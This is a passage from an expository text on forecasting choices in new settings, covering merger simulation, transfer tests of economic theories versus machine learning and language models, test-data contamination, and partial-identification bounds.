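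A commuter who takes BART hardly affects anyone else's choices, but when two airlines merge, each airline's best fare depends on the fares of the others. Forecasters usually predict the effects of a merger with *merger simulation*. They estimate how passengers respond to fares, infer each airline's costs from the fares it charges, and then calculate the new equilibrium with the two airlines under one owner.

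Suppose two airlines fly the same route. Each carries 500 − 3p + q passengers, where p is its own fare in dollars and q is its rival's, and each charges $160. If each sets its fare to maximise its own profit, its cost must be $100 per passenger. After a merger, the single owner gains from raising fares because some passengers who leave one airline move to the other. The most profitable fare is then $175, a rise of 9 per cent.

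This forecast depends on an assumption about how the airlines behaved before the merger. If they had quietly avoided undercutting each other and were already charging the fare that maximized their combined profit, the same $160 fare would imply a cost of $70, and the merger would not change the fare. If nobody can observe the costs, records of fares and passengers on this route could fit both explanations equally well.

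The merger may also change costs. If the airlines had been competing, and merging cut the cost per passenger from $100 to $80, the fare would rise only to $165. A rival might also start flying the route once fares went up.

Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, compared simulated fares with actual fares after five airline mergers in the 1980s. The standard simulations did not generally forecast the new fares accurately. Peters then used post-merger data to trace the errors, and concluded that an important cause was that the airlines departed from the form of competition the simulations assumed.

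In his earlier working paper, *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, he judged the simulations more favourably. He studied six mergers and concluded that the simulations could explain a large part of the price changes, while changes in costs or competition explained most of the rest. The two verdicts partly reflect different standards. A simulation that captures much of the average change may help explain why fares rose, yet be too inaccurate for a regulator deciding whether to allow a particular merger.

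Later models allow for more responses. *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (Li, 2022) lets airlines change the type of service they offer, and examines three mergers completed after the period of its data. An airline that flies a route only through a hub probably has a reason not to fly it directly, such as high costs. A model that ignores this may wrongly predict that the airline will start direct flights as soon as a merger raises fares. Inferring such hidden costs from the airlines' earlier choices materially changed the model's predictions.

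### The dispute over structural models

In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010), Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke used Peters's results as evidence against merger simulation. They argued that economists learn more from experiments, and events that resemble them, than from elaborate models whose assumptions nobody can check. They accepted that a structural model might explain how an effect arises, but wanted its estimates to agree with those from methods that assume less. To predict the effect of a merger, they would look first at what happened after earlier mergers.

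Michael Keane defended structural models in *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics* (2010), arguing that all econometric work depends heavily on assumptions and that structural models differ mainly in that their assumptions are explicit. His point applies to forecasts from past mergers. If fares rose by 8 per cent on average after ten earlier mergers, a regulator who expects 8 per cent after the next one is assuming that it resembles them in competition, costs and the chance of new rivals. This may well be a better assumption than the one in the simulation, but the regulator should still be able to defend it.

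Angrist and Pischke have the stronger case where many similar changes have already happened, since the forecaster can then average their effects. A first railway or a new school subsidy has no such record. The PROGRESA experiment measured the effect of one schedule of payments, and a government that wants to know the effect of a different schedule needs either a new experiment or a model. The tests in Mexico and India also meet much of the sceptics' demand, because they compared the models' predictions with the results of randomised experiments.

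A harder problem for the defenders is that we may be seeing mostly the successes. In every case except BART, the researchers could have known the outcome while still working on the model. If their first version predicted badly, they could change it or decide not to publish. Suppose ten groups each forecast a railway's share of trips with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, and only the most accurate group publishes. Half the time, the published forecast will be within about 0.2 points of the truth, even though no group's method is reliably that accurate.

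The BART papers show how much freedom researchers have even in an honest test. Train and his colleagues chose their model after trying many versions, and he mentions that reasonable forecasts are hard to get from such models. He published both tables, with and without the people who walked. McFadden's 1978 table leaves them out. His 2002 account gives 6.3 and 6.2 per cent as BART's share of work trips without mentioning this, though he does say that the forecast was partly "right for the wrong reasons".

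Failures would be easier to judge if researchers tested their forecasts more often. According to the 2024 transit study, travel forecasters seldom test theirs. *Merger Simulation Evaluation in the U.S. Airline Industry* (Linder, 2023) describes the accuracy of merger simulations as a largely unanswered question. Tran and colleagues found that researchers have also rarely tested route models against real tolls and closures.

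## Do flexible learned models, including language models, predict better in new settings?

A forecaster with plenty of data can use a general-purpose algorithm to find patterns instead of relying on a theory of choice. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) lists bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty and people's future jobs and wages among the things machine learning can now predict better than classic economic models. But a method that predicts better on familiar data may still do worse in a new setting. The merging simulation compared the two approaches on one artificial driver. Other researchers have compared them on people's choices between gambles, on the streets of Manhattan and in simulated households.

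### Lotteries valued by 44 groups of people

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) uses data from experiments in which people priced lotteries. Each lottery has two possible prizes with known probabilities. If someone values an even chance of $10 or nothing as much as a certain $3, then $3 is her *certainty equivalent* for that lottery. The data came from 14 papers and covered 44 groups of participants, with 72 to 8,906 answers per group. Andrews and colleagues treated each group as a separate *domain*.

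They tested two economic theories. In *expected utility*, a person weights the value of each prize by its probability, and one fitted number sets how quickly extra dollars lose value. *Cumulative prospect theory* also distorts the probabilities. It replaces the probability p of the larger prize with the weight

w(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ).

With γ = 0.6 and δ = 1, a 5 per cent chance gets a weight of about 15 per cent, so people who weight chances this way will overpay for long shots. The full theory has four fitted numbers.

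Their two machine-learning methods contain no theory of choice. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts lotteries into groups by yes-or-no questions about the prizes and probabilities. *Kernel regression* predicts the answer for a lottery from the answers for similar ones.

A method's *transfer error* is its average error in a new domain after being fitted to other domains. Because some domains are harder to predict than others, Andrews and colleagues also calculate a *normalised transfer error*, which divides this error by the smallest error that any of their methods achieves when fitted to the new domain itself. *Transfer deterioration* divides the transfer error by the same method's own error when fitted to the new domain. Suppose expected utility is off by $6 in a new domain, but would be off by $5 if fitted to that domain, and the best method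 fitted to it would be off by $4. Expected utility's normalised transfer error is 6/4 = 1.5, and its transfer deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2. Forecasters need the first measure to choose between methods and the second to decide whether to collect new data for a method they have already chosen.

In 38 of the 44 groups, both machine-learning methods predicted held-back answers from the same group better than both theories did. The margins were small. On average, prospect theory had 1.06 times the error of the random forest, and expected utility had 1.21 times.

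The ranking changed when they fitted each method to one group and predicted another. In the easiest transfers, at the 5th percentile, prospect theory and the random forest both had a normalised error of 1.02. At the 95th percentile, the error was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the forest. The forest's error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's but rarely much lower. Fitting the methods to three groups instead of one narrowed the gap.

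### New people and new lotteries

In Andrews and colleagues' study, the machine-learning methods predicted the choices of new groups of people as well as the theories did, but they did worse when the lotteries changed. One of the study's sources had put almost the same 27 lotteries to people in 30 countries, so the researchers could check whether flexible methods learn the quirks of one group and wrongly apply them to the next. With these 30 samples as the domains, the ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable across the methods.

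For example, suppose a forecaster knows only that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A new lottery pays $20 with a 10 per cent chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility theory fits the $3 valuation if the utility of z dollars is z^0.58, and it then predicts a value of just under $11 for the new lottery. A decision tree trained on the $3 valuation can only predict $3 again, which is $8 too low.

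The forecaster could reduce this error without adopting a theory of preferences. If the tree predicted where the answer lies between the two prizes, it would learn 0.3 from the old lottery and predict $13 for the new one, which is only $2 off. This builds in one fact about people, that they don't value a lottery at less than its smallest prize. In the Shanghai taxi study, the length of the shortest path played a similar role as an input to the networks.

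Andrews and colleagues also found that they could predict much of the difference between the methods from the lotteries, without looking at anyone's answers. In three groups, the prizes were the same in every lottery and only the probabilities varied. When the forest learned from one of these groups, its error elsewhere was on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times in all other transfers. Likewise, a forest trained on northern trips with a £3 toll has no basis for predicting what the delivery driver will do at £6.

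This comparison somewhat favours the theories. The researchers fitted prospect theory's four parameters to a single group, but economists and psychologists had designed its formula after studying many choices between lotteries. The forest had to learn everything from one group's answers. A flexible model trained on a wide range of choices might do better. The theories also do not model planning several steps ahead, because valuing a lottery is a single judgement.

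### A sequence model of Manhattan

A *transformer*, the type of neural network behind today's language models, predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on rides through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each sequence listed a ride's starting point, its destination and the compass direction of every street along the way.

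The starting points and destinations came from records of real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes. Some transformers learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn a city's transition rule from routes alone, not whether it can predict how taxi drivers behave. A model would need to do this to predict routes without a map.

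The results looked excellent at first. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the generated routes were valid for pairs of places that did not occur together in training. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

However, a high share of legal moves can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because a column is legal until it is full.

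They therefore looked at longer continuations. Their *compression* test compares two routes that end at the same place and have the same destination. On the small street map used earlier, the walker can reach junction E through B or through D, and the same continuations are legal after either route, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. Their *distinction* test compares routes that end at different places. The walker can go east from both D and E, but she can go east twice only from D, so the model should accept "east, east" after a route to D and reject it after a route to E.

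The researchers then forced detours. At each step, they replaced the model's move with a random legal one, with a probability that they varied.

| Routes in the training data | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |
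| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both transformers predicted a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time, so that measure did not reveal the difference between them. When the researchers chose, for each detour, the legal move that the random-walk model rated least likely, the model's share of valid routes at 75 per cent detours fell further, to 51 per cent.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their procedure added false streets only when a route required them. The map from the random-walk model included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. As a check, they added random errors to valid routes at the model's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, which suggested to them that occasional random errors could not explain the model's false streets.

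The model trained on shortest routes did worst because, like a cloned policy, it had seen few wrong turns. The researchers found the same pattern in the board game Othello. When the researchers forced unusual moves, a model trained on championship games failed immediately, while one trained on artificially generated games still made legal moves almost every time.

### Is the map wrong, or the position on it?

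Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk model and reached a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. As a transformer processes a route, each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. The researchers could use these numbers to identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They could also identify where a legal move would lead in 89.2 per cent of cases.

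To find out whether the model used this information, they altered the numbers to represent the taxi at another intersection, one move from its destination. The model then chose the move that would reach the destination from there in 93 per cent of 200 trials, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted a random intersection. When they removed another part of the numbers, which encodes the direction of the destination, the model still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant places. Training on random walks had thus produced rough counterparts of a map, a position and a goal.

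According to Beckmann and colleagues, the errors arise because the model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping form. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the model can confuse it with another and choose a turn that is legal only at the other one. This happens most often late in a ride that is still far from its destination. The training rides started 9 moves from their destination, but the pairs that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map were typically 32 moves apart. Forced detours also produce long rides that remain far from the destination. These errors differ from the random slips in the check by Vafa and colleagues, so that check does not rule them out.

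The researchers then strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. Without detours, the share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, removing about two thirds of the failures. In a severe version of the detour test, the success rate rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, removing about a quarter. Confusion about position therefore explains many of the failures on ordinary long rides, but the evidence that it explains the detour failures is weaker.

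Their reassessment doesn't extend to the model trained on shortest routes. For that model, they could identify the position with 90 per cent accuracy for only 12.7 per cent of intersections, and none of the rides in the detour test succeeded. This result is more worrying for a forecaster, because real drivers' trips resemble shortest routes more than random walks. A model can learn the streets from random walks, but they contain almost no information about what drivers want. An agent model avoids this trade-off by taking the streets from a map and using the trips only to learn the driver's preferences.

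In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues published a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. According to Beckmann and colleagues, it found limits in how well sequence models transfer between tasks with the same underlying structure, and evidence that the models group together states that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found such grouping in the Manhattan model too, but they consider it partly useful, because a model that confuses two intersections that both allow only north and east will still make a legal next move. This helps little in forecasting a route, since a legal turn can still be the wrong one.

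Changing the training can improve the internal map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item in the sequence. This encourages it to compress the route so far into a summary, which serves the same purpose as the state in a Markov decision process. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small random-walk models, one with this extra training and one without. With the extra training, they could identify the end points of 94.8 per cent of moves, up from 81.9 per cent, but the success rate with detours rose only from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent.

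Even a perfect internal map would be hard to update after a road closure, because the transformer stores each street across many weights that also store other things it has learned. The Manhattan models also can't take another city's street map as input, so the forecaster would have to retrain them on routes from that city.

### Behaviour written as short programs

Some researchers use a flexible model to propose explanations of behaviour and then use probability to choose among them. ROTE, the method in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), prompts a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced an agent's recorded actions. A program might make a robot look for a toy and, once it has one, carry it to a chair.

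ROTE then weighs the programs by Bayes' rule, with a prior that favours short ones. Each program names one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others, so that one unexpected action does not eliminate a program. With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, the named action has a probability of 0.9 and each other action 0.02. If two programs have agreed so far and only one correctly predicts the next action, the odds shift in favour of that program by a factor of 45. ROTE forecasts by averaging the actions named by the most probable programs.

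The method resembles Bayesian inverse planning, but it infers a procedure instead of a goal. Jha and colleagues argue that much everyday behaviour follows routines. An observer can predict that a pedestrian will wait for a green light without knowing where she is going. A routine can also carry over to a new place. The rule "walk along the wall and turn left at each corner" works in any room, while a planner would need an odd set of rewards to reproduce the same behaviour.

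Jha and colleagues tested this in a grid world with walls and coloured blocks. They wrote ten programs for simulated agents, with behaviours ranging from patrolling to collecting all the green blocks. ROTE watched an agent for 20 steps, and the researchers then moved the agent to a different layout. ROTE had to predict the agent's next ten actions there without further observations. It was significantly more accurate than three other methods: a behavioural clone, a language model that predicted actions directly, and AutoToM, a form of inverse planning in which a language model suggests possible goals and beliefs. ROTE was less accurate in the new layout than in the original one.

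This is good evidence that programs can transfer, but the agents in the test were themselves short programs, which gave ROTE an advantage. The researchers criticise inverse reinforcement learning for needing a lot of data and being brittle, but they did not compare ROTE with it, so the result doesn't show whether ROTE would predict better than a planner with a fitted reward.

They also tested ROTE on people, but without moving them to a new layout. Ten participants acted out the ten behaviours in their own way, and ROTE predicted their next actions about as well as other people did. It predicted repetitive patterns, such as moving up whenever possible and down otherwise, better than the human observers did. The observers were better at predicting someone who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner, a behaviour that is easier to predict if you understand the goal.

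Routines and plans are not sharply distinct, because a program can include a search for the shortest path, as some of the ten simulated agents' programs did. A program to "find the nearest green block and take the shortest path to it" contains both a goal and a planner, so it is an agent model in the sense used here. In a household simulation with harder tasks, ROTE again outperformed the other methods, but it did much worse when the researchers restricted it to simple machines that switch between a few fixed states. They suggest that inverse planning may suit such tasks better.

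Theory can also enter through the training data. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network trained first on artificial data from a structural model and then on real data. The structural model gave the network a sensible starting point, and the real data could correct the structural model's errors. The resulting network priced financial options substantially better than either the structural model or a network trained only on real data. Option prices are not individual choices, but a forecaster could apply the same procedure to the delivery driver by training a network on simulated trips from a fitted agent model before training it on her real ones.

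### A language model trained on psychology experiments

A language model's training data cover a far wider range of situations than those of a random forest trained on one group's lotteries. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used this breadth to predict human choices. They took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 60,000 participants in total. Given an experiment's instructions and a participant's choices so far, the resulting model, Centaur, predicts the next choice.

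Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted the behaviour of participants outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. They also report that it generalised to new cover stories, altered task structures and new domains. These tests differ greatly in difficulty.

| Change to the experiment | What is new for the forecaster |
|---|---|
| Other people play the same machines | The agents |
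| The machines become fishing lakes with the same payouts | The wording, but not the choices or their results |
| A third machine appears | The setting |
| Participants solve logic puzzles instead | The setting and the kind of thinking it requires |

Predicting the choices of new participants is useful, but the lottery data already suggest that flexible methods do this well. The third machine is closer to the delivery driver's move south, because past choices do not determine how someone would use the new option.

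A model can also predict many of a participant's choices from earlier ones without using the instructions. If people stay with the same machine nine times out of ten, a model that always repeats the last choice is right 90 per cent of the time. But if participants are told in the instructions that the machines have swapped payouts, most would switch, and the model would wrongly predict that they stay. A forecaster who wants to use Centaur in a new setting should therefore check its forecasts for the first choice and for the choices just after a rule changes.

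The main dispute about Centaur is whether its success supports Binz and colleagues' view that it is a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that Centaur predicts behaviour remarkably well, but raises theoretical concerns about this interpretation. Two systems can make the same choices for different reasons, so matching people's behaviour does not show that Centaur works like the human mind.

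Centaur could be a poor theory of the mind and still forecast well in experiments similar to those in its training data. But without a theory, it is harder to tell which experiments are similar enough. A forecaster can't tell from Centaur's weights which features of an experiment it accounts for, whereas prospect theory's formula shows that it covers any pair of prizes but leaves out, for example, how long people have to wait for the money.

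Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about where three people sit to find a related gap between success and understanding in language models of 2024. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 0.21 on the compression test, because it often allowed different continuations after descriptions that left the same seating arrangements possible. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its score is no guide to how current models would do. The test is still useful because it can reveal inconsistencies that accuracy alone does not show.

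### Simulated players in new games

A language model can also simulate a person. The forecaster describes a situation, asks the model what it would do, and repeats this with different simulated people. Manning and Horton, in *General Social Agents* (2025), use this approach to predict play in games without human data. They give the simulated players instructions based on theories of behaviour, and use people's choices in a few related games to select the instructions that work.

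The following game shows why an instruction may carry over to a new setting better than a record of choices. Two players each ask for an amount between $11 and $20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly $1 less than the other also gets a $20 bonus. Someone who expects the other player to ask for $20 should ask for $19, and someone who expects $19 should ask for $18. Suppose the records show that most people ask for $19 or $18. If the range changes to between $1 and $10, those records are useless, but the instruction "assume that the other player thinks one step less far than you do" still gives an answer. Someone who expects the other player to ask for $10 should ask for $9.

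The instruction works much as a planner does in an agent model. It stays the same when the game changes, and the language model works out what it implies under the new rules. The forecaster therefore does not have to write the game as a set of states, actions and transitions, which can be difficult for an informal situation such as a negotiation. But a language model may not follow the instruction as exactly as a planner follows its equations. It may misread the rules, draw on something else it has learned, or give a different answer when the description is reworded.

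### When the test was in the training data

A language model's training text may already describe a setting that the forecaster considers new. If that text included an article reporting that 72 per cent of people chose option A in an experiment, the model could predict 72 per cent without being able to work out what people would do. Leaving the experiment out of later training does not solve the problem. Llama 3.1 had already learned from a huge body of text before Binz and colleagues trained it on human choices, and that text may have included descriptions of the experiments they later used as tests.

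Even modest leakage of this kind can distort a result. Suppose a model predicts 80 per cent of choices correctly in a test with 100 games. If 50 of the games were in its training data and it is right 95 per cent of the time on those, it is right only 65 per cent of the time on the other 50, which is the accuracy a forecaster should expect on a new game.

Researchers at the US Federal Reserve (Dunn, Meade and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in *Teaching to the Test*. They asked language models to classify passages from the minutes of the committee that sets American interest rates, and used the minutes' publication schedule to separate text the models could have seen from text that was certainly new. Some models did worse on the new text. This task differs from predicting choices, but published experiments can leak into training data in the same way.

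The problem is smaller for the other models in this comparison. Andrews and colleagues fitted their random forests only to the chosen groups, and Vafa and colleagues trained their transformers from scratch, so both teams knew exactly what data their models were trained on. Binz and colleagues placed their test data in a restricted-access repository. This makes future models less likely to be trained on the data, but it cannot remove the effect of any of it that Llama had already been trained on.

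Manning and Horton's use of new games is a better safeguard, because a new game has no published results. A forecaster can also change a well-known experiment in a way that should change people's choices. If option A becomes $5 less valuable and the model still predicts 72 per cent, it has probably recalled the old result. Even if the forecast moves in the right direction, it can move by the wrong amount, so the forecaster still needs to run the altered experiment with real people.

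## How can a forecaster tell beforehand how far to trust a prediction?

The forecast that the lunchtime walker would choose the café on 59 per cent of trips in her new district was based on records of many thousands of trips. Suppose instead that the forecaster has records of only 100 trips from each layout, and that the walker chose the café on 73 of them in layout A and 77 in layout B. The best guess is still 59 per cent, but with so few trips it is very unreliable.

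The log-odds of the café are g − c in layout A, g in layout B and g − 4c in the new district. We can write the last of these in terms of the other two:

g − 4c = 4(g − c) − 3g.

So the forecast takes four times the log-odds from layout A and subtracts three times those from layout B, and it multiplies the sampling errors by the same numbers. With n trips and a café share of p, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), which gives 0.225 for layout A and 0.238 for layout B. The standard error of the forecast is then

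√(4² × 0.225² + 3² × 0.238²) ≈ 1.15,

and the 95 per cent interval for her café share runs from 13 to 93 per cent.

If the café is d blocks farther away than the doughnut shop, the multipliers are d for layout A and 1 − d for layout B. The error therefore grows with distance from the recorded layouts.

| Extra blocks to the café | Forecast | Standard error of log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
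| 0 (layout B) | 77% | 0.24 | 68–84% |
| 1 (layout A) | 73% | 0.23 | 64–81% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.51 | 45–86% |
| 4 (new district) | 59% | 1.15 | 13–93% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.11 | 0–99% |

The forecaster would need about 3,100 trips from each layout to forecast the new district to within about 10 percentage points. A more complicated planner may have no short formula for the error, but the forecaster can draw new samples from the recorded trips, refit the model to each sample and run the planner in the new setting each time. The spread of the results shows how far sampling error could move the forecast.

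### An assumption that narrows the range

The estimate of c, the walker's dislike of each block walked, is 0.21 with a standard error of 0.33, so these records do not even show that she dislikes walking. Most forecasters would be willing to assume that she doesn't like it, so c can't be negative. The café is three blocks further away in the new district than in layout A, so under that assumption she can't choose it more often in the new district. This caps the forecast near 73 per cent, or about 81 per cent allowing for sampling error. The bottom of the range stays at about 13 per cent.

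But she may enjoy walking at lunchtime. If c is −0.2 and g is 0.95, she chooses the café on 76 per cent of trips in layout A and 72 per cent in layout B, though in samples of 100 trips the figures could easily be 73 and 77 per cent. In the new district she would choose it on 85 per cent of trips, which is above the cap. More data would not correct the forecast while the assumption stayed in the model. The fitted cost would settle at zero, and the forecast at about 74 per cent with a very narrow interval. After about a thousand trips in each layout, though, the forecaster could notice the mistake, because it would be fairly clear that she chose the café more often when it was further away.

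### Do all the models that fit give the same forecast?

Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. To look for the rest, the forecaster can collect every model that fits the records about as well as the best one, run each in the new setting and compare their predictions. The models should vary in both the form of the reward and its weights.

Suppose the records again cover many thousands of trips, so the shares of 73 and 77 per cent are exact. The earlier forecast assumed that every block of walking deters her equally. The deterrent effect of a walk might instead rise with the logarithm of its length, if she hardly notices another block once she is on her way, or with its square, if she gets tired. All three models fit both layouts perfectly. Their forecasts for the share of trips on which she will choose the café in the new district are 67 per cent (logarithm), 59 per cent (equal effect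 per block) and 38 per cent (square).

Agreement between planners can also increase confidence in a forecast. On the small street map, the two softmax planners gave probabilities of 43 and 58 per cent for the first turn when all roads were open, but both gave 27 per cent after the closure. A forecaster who did not know which planner matched the walker better could trust the forecast for after the closure more. Agreement should increase confidence only if the models differ in relevant ways, because otherwise they may all make the same mistake about how she plans.

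Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes a research programme that shows this dependence on assumptions. The researcher starts with very weak assumptions, adds others step by step, and reports how each changes the range of possible answers. For the walker, with exact records from both layouts, the steps might look like this.

| Assumptions | Forecast for the café |
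|---|---|
| None about how distance affects her | 0–100% |
| A longer walk never attracts her | 0–73% |
| Softmax choice, with a cost that follows one of the three curves | 38–67% |
| Softmax choice, with the same cost for every block | 59% |

An employer can rely on the second row to judge whether the café will lose business. Deciding how many lunches to order depends on the last row, so the employer should ask what supports it.

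### Bounds when the hidden influences are unknown

Softmax choice implies a particular distribution for the influences on the agent that the forecaster can't observe. Christensen and Connault developed a way to measure how much a forecast depends on such a distribution. They consider all distributions within a distance δ of the assumed one, keep those that still explain the recorded choices for some values of the other parameters, and report the smallest and largest forecasts that result. There are infinitely many distributions to search, but they reduce the search to a problem with a few unknowns, roughly one for each condition that the distribution has to meet.

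One of their measures of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(f/f*) under f, where f is the alternative distribution and f* is the assumed one. If f* is a standard normal distribution and f is the same curve shifted by μ, the divergence is μ²/2. The forecaster can use this example to help judge whether a given δ is large.

In their first example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. In one type of market, exactly one firm enters 75 per cent of the time. If the influences on profit are normally distributed, the model forecasts that a tax will reduce this share to 14.3 per cent. As δ, the allowed distance from that distribution, grows, the range of forecasts widens until it runs from 0 to 37.9 per cent. At a δ of 0.2, the range already runs from 0 to about 32 per cent. This distance is equivalent to a shift of about 0.6 units in one firm's costs, compared with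 a tax of 1.5 units. The model therefore supports the claim that the share will fall by about half or more, but the 14.3 per cent forecast depends largely on assuming a normal distribution.

The second example is a firm that decides in each period whether to operate. A subsidy cuts its cost of entry by 10 per cent. Under the usual Gumbel distribution, the probability that it enters when demand is high rises from 93.6 to 95.0 per cent. With other distributions, the forecast can be anything from 93.6 to 100 per cent, so the subsidy might have no effect but would not reduce entry.

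A quicker method measures how sensitive the forecast is to tiny changes in the distribution and extrapolates to larger ones. The range is the forecast ± √(sδ), where s is the measured sensitivity, here 0.020. At a δ of 0.15, the range is 89.5 to 100.4 per cent. The upper end is impossible, and the lower end wrongly implies that the subsidy could discourage entry. The method works well only for very small departures from the assumed distribution.

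### Bounds for a new set of options

Molinari also explains the economist Charles Manski's 2007 method for forecasting choices from a new set of options. It uses no formula for utility. Each person ranks all the options, and the only unknowns are the shares of the population with each ranking. The forecaster finds every set of shares that reproduces the recorded choices, and then the smallest and largest forecasts these sets allow. Both steps are linear programs, which computers solve easily.

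Suppose 70 per cent of office workers choose a café over a doughnut shop when those are the only options, and 60 per cent choose the doughnut shop over a noodle bar. A new district has all three. At most 40 per cent of workers prefer noodles to doughnuts, so at least 30 of the 70 per cent who prefer the café to doughnuts must also prefer it to noodles. The café's share is therefore between 30 and 70 per cent. Softmax choice gives a single figure of 58 per cent, but the extra precision comes entirely from the formula. If the forecaster also learns that 75 per cent choose the café over the noodle bar, the range narrows to between 45 and 70 per cent.

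These bounds require that people's rankings do not depend on the options they face. They would fail if noodle lovers tended to take jobs near noodle bars. The method also assumes that people notice every option. Molinari describes models of limited attention in which adding an option can raise the share of people who choose an existing one. For example, a noodle bar that opened next to the café might raise the café's share by bringing people to that side of the street.

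Bounds can be too wide to use, especially when firms respond to one another and more than one equilibrium is possible. Canen and Song (2021), in *Counterfactual Analysis Under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement*, suggest giving priority to the parameter values whose forecasts change least when the rule that selects the equilibrium changes slightly.

For example, suppose two bakers are considering opening on a street that has room for only one. Under one set of costs, the probability that the first baker opens is 40 to 45 per cent, depending on which baker opens when either could. Under another set that fits the data equally well, it is 30 to 70 per cent. Canen and Song would prefer the first set. They argue that a forecast is unreliable if it depends on something the forecaster knows little about. But stability does not make a forecast more likely to be true, and they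 accept that the width of the narrower range does not show how informative the data are. A forecaster should still report the full range of 30 to 70 per cent.

### When someone must choose one policy

Engineers who build a robot from demonstrations can't give it a range of policies. If many rewards explain the expert's behaviour, they need a rule for choosing what the robot will do in a new setting. Lazzati and Metelli divide the existing rules into three main groups:

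- A *best-case* rule picks any reward that fits and plans with it, which works well if that reward happens to be the true one.
- A *worst-case* rule picks the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. It needs a limit on the size of rewards, because otherwise every policy could have an infinite loss. It can be too cautious, and it is generally hard to compute.
- An *average* rule gives each reward a weight and picks the policy with the smallest average loss.

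Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average rule as a compromise. They show that it amounts to planning with the average of the feasible rewards, which is much simpler than comparing policies under every reward.

A rule that is good for acting on someone's behalf can be bad for forecasting what she will do. Suppose a colleague is fetching lunch for the walker, and two models fit her past choices equally well. In the first, a café meal is worth 10 to her, noodles 6 and a doughnut nothing. The second swaps the values of the café meal and the doughnut. The average rule chooses noodles, which are worth 6 on average against 5 for each of the others. The worst-case rule also chooses noodles, because they are only 4 below her favourite in either model, so they are a sensible choice for the colleague. But a walker who always picks what she likes best would never buy noodles under either model. A forecaster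 who planned with the average reward would predict noodles every day, while one who averaged the two models' forecasts would correctly leave noodles out.

### Why equal weights on rewards are not neutral

An average also depends on its weights. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even the common choice of giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others.

Suppose the left-hand road leads to a bakery, and the right-hand road leads to a square with a café and a noodle bar. The walker's reward for each of the three places is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1, so each place has a one-third probability of being the best. Before seeing any trips, the forecaster therefore gives a probability of two thirds to her taking the right-hand road. A full policy also includes what she would do if she were in the square. The two policies that start with the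 left-hand road each have a probability of one sixth, and the two that start with the right-hand road each have a probability of one third.

Lazzati and Metelli replace these weights with others that make every policy equally likely in the recorded setting. They note that the policies may not be equally likely in the new setting. Whether a forecaster should want them to be is also debatable, since two places to eat give the walker more reasons to turn right.

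With their weights, the average reward for an expert who always takes the best action is 1 for the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 for the others. For a softmax agent with the log-sum value, the average reward is log π(a | s), up to a scale factor.

This second result means that averaging over all the feasible rewards turns the agent model back into a behavioural clone. If we give the softmax planner log π(a | s) as its reward and set the noise to 1, a value of zero in every state satisfies the planner's equation, because log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0. The planner then returns the old policy π, whatever the new transition rule is. The taxi driver takes the right-hand road 71 per cent of the time, and the planner still forecasts 71 per cent after the council reverses the signs.

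Lazzati and Metelli's simulations on a grid of 100 squares show much the same tendency. In the new setting, each arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction. The policies their rule produced tended to repeat the expert's old actions, and resembled policies designed to match how often the expert took each action in each state. Lazzati and Metelli note that Fu and colleagues had already found that the log π reward could cause errors in new environments, and had therefore restricted the reward. An agent model predicts better than a clone only if something beyond the recorded policy, such as a short list of features or records from a second setting, gives reason to prefer some feasible rewards over others.

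### Keep whole settings out of the fitting

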